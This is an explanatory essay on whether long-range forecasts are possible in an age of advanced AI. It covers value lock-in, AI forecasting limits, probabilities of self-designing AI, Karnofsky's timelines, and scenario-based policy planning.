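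In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks events this century are fairly likely to have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. Political change has been constant so far, but he thinks it could stop, just as a roulette wheel spins unpredictably and then comes to rest. Rulers have died, failed to pass on their values and depended on people who could rebel. To show how AI could remove these limits, MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AI to imitate him closely and fills the government, police and army with copies.

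A regime with imperfect control at the start could still last indefinitely. It might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Applying the earlier formula for yearly risks to these periods shows why it matters whether the risk falls. If each period had a 10% chance of ending the regime, its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, would be 35%, and that chance would approach zero as more periods passed. But if the risk started at 10% and halved with every period, the regime would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

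Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book, that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age as people do, but it changes too, and it stops working properly as everything around it changes. Hanson also finds it easy to imagine immortal beings competing with one another without any of them taking over. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

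A reader of the essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that beings able to redesign themselves would evolve faster, and that those who locked in their values would lose to those who could still change. This seems right where there is real competition, but it would not apply to a regime that already controlled the world. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether anyone could gain such control. Karnofsky, who also thinks lock-in is plausible, admits in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-In* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

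Even if lock-in is coming, it may not help today's forecasters. Suppose that one of four equally likely regimes will take permanent control by 2060. A forecaster in 2061 could confidently predict which regime will rule in 2126, but a forecaster in 2026 could give each only a 25% chance.

Uncertainty usually grows the further ahead we forecast, but lock-in would still change that. In this example, the forecast for 2126 is no harder than the one for 2061, because nothing relevant changes in between. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some feature of the future. MacAskill expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century. That would be a large drop, but two thirds of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

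### Could AI do the forecasting?

More intelligent machines might be able to predict further ahead than people can. In the 1998 debate, Mike Lorrey argued that Vinge's wall was a horizon, which would move further away as people became more intelligent. Forethought likewise expects advanced AI to model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead.

Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that a lack of intelligence is what limits forecasts. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his working paper on the subject. He argues that AI can't predict a coin toss because it would have to measure too many things too exactly, and that societies are even harder to predict because people react to one another. In one of his examples, 160 teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how the families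 would fare a year later, and did "only slightly better" than chance. Sunstein thinks this is because so many interacting influences shape a life that even a very rich dataset leaves most of them out.

He accepts that AI may forecast better than people in some cases and may give accurate ranges of probability even for complex systems. If an event has probability *q* given everything anyone could find out, the best possible forecast is *q*, and its expected Brier score, a measure of error, is *q*(1 − *q*). For a coin toss this is 0.25, however intelligent the forecaster. An AI can do better only by finding information that makes one result more likely than the other.

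Better information may not help much either. If errors double every five years, as in the earlier illustration, an AI that measured the present a thousand times more accurately than people can could forecast usefully only about 50 years further ahead.

AI could be more useful for forecasting slow-moving subjects, where knowledge of causes helps. An AI forecaster could study every country's nuclear programme for months, while Tetlock's experts spent about a minute on each. But it would also be forecasting a society full of other AI systems, some as capable as itself, and would have trouble predicting their actions, just as people have trouble predicting Deep Blue's moves.

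Competitions between AI and human forecasters can show which is better at questions that resolve within weeks or months. Even an AI that won every competition would have no record of forecasting a century ahead, so people would have to decide whether to trust its long-range forecasts without a direct test. They would also have to ask who controlled it, because a government could publish its AI's forecasts to influence the outcome.

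### Can someone hold both claims?

Someone who distrusts all forecasts about the next century may contradict themselves by predicting that AI will eventually design itself, depending on what exactly they predict.

| Claim | What makes it easier or harder to defend |
|---|---|
| AI will eventually do all AI R&D | It needs to come true only once, in any year |
| AI will do all AI R&D by 2036 | Present trends are relevant, but ten more years may not be enough |
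| If AI does all AI R&D and *r* is above 1, progress will accelerate | It leaves open whether either condition will hold |
| In 2126 most people will live on income from machines' work | It depends on laws and bargains that people have not yet made |

The claim that AI will eventually design and program itself has no deadline, so the chance that it has come true grows the longer people keep trying. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI can never do all AI R&D, or that people will prevent it forever, and otherwise a 2% chance each year that it happens if it hasn't already. The chance that it will have happened is then 32% after 25 years, 69% after a century and 80% after three centuries. By contrast, a forecast that most adults will still work for a living on a particular date becomes less likely to be true the further away that date is, because something could overturn it in each extra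 year.

A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that something will happen eventually and still have very little idea when it will happen or what society will be like afterwards. Similarly, biologists can be sure that a person will die without knowing the year or the cause.

This defence is weaker for AI than for human mortality, because everyone in earlier generations has died, whereas no AI has designed its successor unaided. The 20% and the 2% are therefore judgments with no base rate behind them. Someone who distrusts forecasts should give the undated claim a moderate probability, not treat it as certain.

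Making the claim conditional also makes it easier to defend. "AI will design itself if research continues and nobody stops it" doesn't require predicting wars or treaties. But a forecast of what will actually happen has to account for them, which lowers its probability.

Self-designing AI is also easier to predict because the claim is mostly about what machines can do, although governments could require people to stay involved. The forecasts in *The Year 2000* were most accurate about computing, and predicting that a machine will be able to train a better one doesn't require predicting wages or family life.

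Self-designing AI doesn't have to be certain to make long-run forecasts less reliable. Suppose a forecast about work in 2126 has a 40% chance of being right if AI never designs itself and a 10% chance if it does. If there is a 30% chance of self-designing AI by then, the forecast has a 31% chance of being right. If there is a 70% chance, that falls to 19%. To keep the full 40%, the forecaster would have to be sure that AI won't design itself in the next hundred years, which is also a century-long forecast about AI.

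Distrust of long-range forecasts is a reason to doubt anyone who gives a confident date for full automation and then describes in detail how people will live a lifetime later, but it doesn't support the claim that humans will continue to design AI.

### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky considers AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which would include AI research, and discusses how strong the evidence must be to take forecasts of it seriously. In 2021 he gave such AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon no longer be the main force in world events.

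Karnofsky understands why people find this too wild to believe. Very few start-ups become the next Google, so it is reasonable to doubt someone who says theirs will. Similarly, humanity may have between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so any given century seems very unlikely to be the most important.

He replies that this century is not a random one. If people start settling the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, each century has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the one in which they start. He admits that this is about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. He adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that people began trying to build AI less than a century ago. He concludes that careful estimates can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork.

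The estimate that ignores how AI works gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, or odds of one to four. Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds is odds of two to one, which is eight times higher. To justify the increase, the detailed evidence about AI has to be eight times as likely if such AI arrives this century as if it doesn't. That is a substantial requirement, but ordinary evidence is often that strong.

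A sceptic can answer that Karnofsky chose a favourable starting point. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two hundred years, and AI of this kind might raise annual growth to 100% or more, so someone who starts from those two centuries will need much stronger evidence. Karnofsky replies that growth accelerated over the longer run of history, and that one projection of that pattern implies growth above 30% a year by some time between 2043 and 2065. The sceptic can doubt the projection because growth has not accelerated in that way for two centuries. Karnofsky agrees that it shouldn't be relied on much, and the growth record makes him especially sceptical of very early dates.

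Both sides have a point because they are discussing different claims. The growth record is a strong reason to demand good evidence for predictions of explosive economic growth. It is much less relevant to whether AI will do AI research, since a company could replace its researchers with AI without doubling the world economy every year. Someone who predicts that life in 2126 will be much like life today also needs evidence, given how different life today is from life in 1926.

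### Planning without a forecast

Governments still have to make decisions whose effects will last for decades. They can use scenarios to check whether a policy would work in several different futures, without having to say which is most likely.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the "Plateau" scenario, good data runs short and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap open models, which anyone can download and adapt, spread the benefits widely. In the other, a late breakthrough leads to powerful open models that criminals use for a wave of cyberattacks.

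The two endings share the same history until mid-2027, which makes them useful for testing a ban on open models. The ban would do harm in the first ending but might prevent a disaster in the second. A government that can't tell which is coming could pay for better defences against cyberattacks, which would be useful in both, or prepare a restriction that takes effect only if open models pass an agreed test of hacking ability. These options are safer than an immediate ban or a promise never to restrict anything, and a government can see this without knowing the probability of each ending.

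Readers can still mistake such a set of scenarios for a forecast. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole of AI R&D at least three times as fast. These have 2^9, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The team used its own judgment to discard those it found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI R&D, which alone removed 128 combinations. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did this because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly is therefore not a measure of how likely a bad ending is.

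Parts of a scenario can also go out of date. The team stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, and in "Plateau" progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. That does not fit OpenAI's figures for its own research agents, which roughly doubled their success rates between March and October 2026. The scenario was closer on coding agents, which it expected to become routine in software teams by mid-2026. The team said it was not predicting anything, so the mismatch does not count as a failed forecast, but a planner using "Plateau" now would have to move the plateau to a later date.

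"Plateau" covers only about four years. If planners asked the same nine questions again each decade for a century, there would be 2^90 possible histories, more than a billion billion billion. Ten endings could not represent them, and the questions that matter in the 2090s may be about things nobody has imagined yet. Scenarios are therefore most useful for choosing policies that people can revise every few years, and for identifying decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as releasing a model that anyone can copy.
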